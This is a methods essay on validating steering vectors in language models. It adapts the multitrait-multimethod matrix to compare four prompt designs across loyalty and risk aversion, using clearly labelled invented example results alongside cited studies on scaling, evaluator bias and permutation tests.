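*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) covers part of the comparison. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths built one vector from Gemma 2 9B's repeated choices between gambles and another from the sure amounts it would accept in place of each gamble. Both vectors changed the model's later choices, while a third, built from words about risk and safety, had little effect. The first two methods both make the model weigh money against risk, so they are two versions of a priority prompt.

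*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares a model's own action with its judgement of what a character called Dana should do. The model writes out its reasoning before giving the judgement, but its action is the first token it generates. A gap between the two could therefore come partly from the chance to reason, so a fair comparison of the designs would use the same answer format throughout.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

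Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a "trait-method unit", because its scores reflect both the trait and the way of measuring it. They propose measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

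A 1934 study measured schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty using both classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of the two traits had a correlation of 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy had a correlation of only 0.13 with courtesy on the test. Scores agreed much more when they shared a method than when they shared a trait. The pattern was similar in laboratory animals. Hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when an activity wheel measured both, while two different devices for measuring hunger correlated at 0.48.

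Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods correlate clearly above zero.
2. Those correlations are higher than the ones between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They are also higher than the ones between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

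They thought most tests of individual differences would fail the third requirement. The fourth needs at least three traits, since two traits have only one relationship between them.

Contreras (2026) applied this approach to language models in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, writing 240 direct statements and 60 scenario questions about tendencies such as refusing too often. The two formats ranked the 25 models on the same intended tendencies in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07).

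A model's tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content can distort such scores. A model with a strong trait should agree with statements that describe the trait and disagree with statements that describe its opposite, so the two sets of answers should correlate negatively across models. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* instead reports positive correlations of 0.61 to 0.81 for the Big Five traits across 56 models.

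*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the requirements to 56 benchmarks by checking whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a matrix whose methods include direct, paraphrased and cross-lingual prompts. Both papers compare scores across models. A researcher studying steering vectors in a single model would instead use the cosines between vectors and the changes in trait scores.

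### A procedure with eight vectors

Applying each of the four designs to two traits gives eight vectors. Loyalty and risk aversion make a good pair because they can vary separately within one situation. Suppose Sam works for a friend's small firm and a rival offers Sam a job. Each firm offers a choice between a fixed salary and a share of the profits. Staying is the loyal choice and the salary is the cautious one, so Sam's four options cover every combination of the two traits.

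| Design | Loyalty contrast | Risk-aversion contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | It is right for Sam to stay, or to leave | It is right for Sam to take the salary, or the share |
| Perspective | Answer as someone who stands by friends, or who drops them | Answer as someone who avoids gambles, or who enjoys them |
| Person-choice | As Sam, stay or leave | As Sam, take the salary or the share |
| Priority | The friend's needs come before Sam's career, or after it | A secure income comes before the chance of more, or after it |

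The comparison then has five steps:

1. Write a few hundred varied situations of this kind and divide them into building, development and held-out sets.
2. Build all eight vectors from the same situations, with the same number of pairs, layer, answer format and reading position. Half of the options on each side of a loyalty contrast should involve a salary and half a share of the profits, so that caution cancels out. Balance staying and leaving in the same way for risk aversion.
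3. Scale the vectors to the same length and add each one at the same fraction of the typical activation length. Choose that fraction on the development set.
4. Steer the model with each vector on the held-out situations, ask all four types of question, and score every answer for both traits. This gives 32 combinations of vector and question type, and 64 average scores. Run the unsteered model and random vectors as well.
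5. Compute the cosine between every pair of vectors. Of the 28 pairs, 12 share a trait, 4 share a design and 12 share neither.

### Vectors that follow the trait or the design

These invented cosines cover four of the eight vectors and show two possible results:

| Pair of vectors | What they share | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty by judgement, loyalty by perspective | Trait | 0.60 | 0.15 |
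| Risk aversion by judgement, risk aversion by perspective | Trait | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Loyalty by judgement, risk aversion by judgement | Design | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Loyalty by perspective, risk aversion by perspective | Design | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Loyalty by judgement, risk aversion by perspective | Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Loyalty by perspective, risk aversion by judgement | Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In result 1, the vectors group by trait, meaning that pairs that share a trait have higher cosines than all other pairs. In result 2, they group by prompt design. In that case, the two judgement vectors might both consist largely of the general approval that Liga and colleagues found. An intermediate result, where sharing a trait raises the cosine but sharing a design raises it more, would mean that the vectors contain something of the trait but more that comes from the design.

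The cosines need to be compared with each other rather than with zero, because directions for different traits can share a component that raises all their cosines. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* measured directions from fine-tuning for 24 traits, and all 276 pairs had positive cosines, even pairs of opposite traits. A shared direction made up about 52% of each one's length, which by itself would give any two of them a cosine of about 0.27 (0.52²).

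Low cosines can also be misleading, because Venkatesh and Kurapath showed that quite different vectors can have similar effects on a trait. Braun found the same for vectors from different prompt types. Researchers should therefore use the steering scores to judge whether a vector is useful. The next table gives invented changes in score, in points out of 100, averaged over the three question types not used to build the vector.

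| Vector | Result 1: loyalty | Result 1: risk aversion | Result 2: loyalty | Result 2: risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, judgement | 12 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Loyalty, perspective | 15 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Loyalty, person-choice | 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Loyalty, priority | 10 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Risk aversion, judgement | 3 | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Risk aversion, perspective | 2 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Risk aversion, person-choice | 3 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
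| Risk aversion, priority | 2 | 12 | 7 | 6 |

We can summarise each design by its specificity in the competing-target test. In result 1, the judgement design has a specificity of 12 − 3 = 9 for loyalty and 11 − 3 = 8 for risk aversion, an average of 8.5. The averages for the other three designs are 11, 8 and 8.5. In result 2, all four averages are 1 or −1, although the judgement vectors raise both scores by 8 or 9 points.

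Suppose the researcher sets 5 points as the smallest useful difference. A result counts as a trait result if the whole confidence interval for a design's average specificity is above 5. It counts as a design result if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5 and the size of the effect depends on the design. Any other result is undecided. A vector that works only on the question type that produced it also reflects the design, so the researcher should report its scores on that question type separately.

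The evil vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues built provide a real example of testing across formats. These are the separate gains behind the averages with GPT-4.1 mini as the evaluator model:

| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

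The average gain was 11.9 points when the test matched the vector's source and 12.3 when it didn't, so the vectors had no advantage on their own format. Dialogues gave larger gains with every vector. Testing each vector only on its own format would have made the dialogue vector look best, at 18.8 points, although it had the smallest average gain. The table can't show whether the vectors isolate evil from other traits, because that requires testing a second trait.

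### Keeping the comparison fair

Unequal vector lengths can make one design look stronger than another. Kocielnik and colleagues found that raw lengths varied more than 100-fold across layers. They scaled each vector to length 1 and then multiplied it by the standard deviation of the model's activations along it. If that standard deviation is 2 for a judgement vector and 6 for a perspective vector, their method adds three times as much of the perspective vector. Another method scales each vector to a fixed fraction of the typical activation length. A ranking of the designs is more convincing if it holds under both methods and at several doses.

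Models also differ in how strongly they respond to any vector. In the card game, steering effects varied about ten times as much in Qwen as in Ministral. Dividing the effects by the spread of random vectors' effects cut the gap between the most and least responsive models from 9.8-fold to 1.9-fold. On the risk questionnaire, though, the same correction widened the gap from 4.2-fold to 5.7-fold. Comparing the designs within each model before averaging is therefore safer.

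An evaluator model may rate answers higher for the style that one design produces. In Contreras's study, evaluator models' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. If perspective vectors make answers longer or more theatrical, an evaluator could wrongly rate those answers as more loyal. Correcting for length may not be enough. Models' self-descriptions on a broad factor for responsiveness to the user correlated at 0.53 with the evaluators' ratings and 0.18 with people's, and the correlation with the evaluators remained after controlling for length and formatting. People should therefore rate some answers from every design without knowing which vector produced them. The researcher can also count how often the model picks each of Sam's four options, which doesn't require rating style.

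Tuning on the test cases can also favour a design by accident. Zhu and colleagues chose the layer with the largest steering effect on four gambles, then reported the effect on the same four gambles. The best layer also depended on the question, and for the vector from repeated choices it was layer 39 for the gambles but layer 8 for rating the risk of real-life events. Using one layer for all eight vectors could therefore put some designs at a disadvantage. A good compromise is to report results both at a common layer and at each design's own best layer, after trying the same number of settings for each design on the development set.

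Too few situations can make two vectors for the same trait look unrelated. To check for this, the researcher can split the building set in half, build each vector twice, and compute the cosine r between the two versions. The expected reliability of a vector from the full set is

2r / (1 + r)

If r is 0.5, the reliability is 0.67. Two vectors with that reliability would have an expected cosine of about 0.67 even if they represented the same direction, provided their random errors were independent. Vectors built from the same situations share some of those errors, which can raise the cosine. To avoid this, the researcher can compare a judgement vector from one half with a perspective vector from the other half.

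Even with many situations, eight vectors are too few for some statistical tests. Kocielnik and colleagues used a permutation test, which checks how often shuffled labels would give a pattern as strong as the real one. Their seven vectors allowed only 21 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.048. All four models gave that value, which the researchers warn against treating as evidence. With two traits and four designs, swapping the trait labels within each design gives only eight distinct arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 0.125. A third trait, such as altruism, would raise the number of arrangements to 216 and make it possible to test Campbell and Fiske's fourth requirement.
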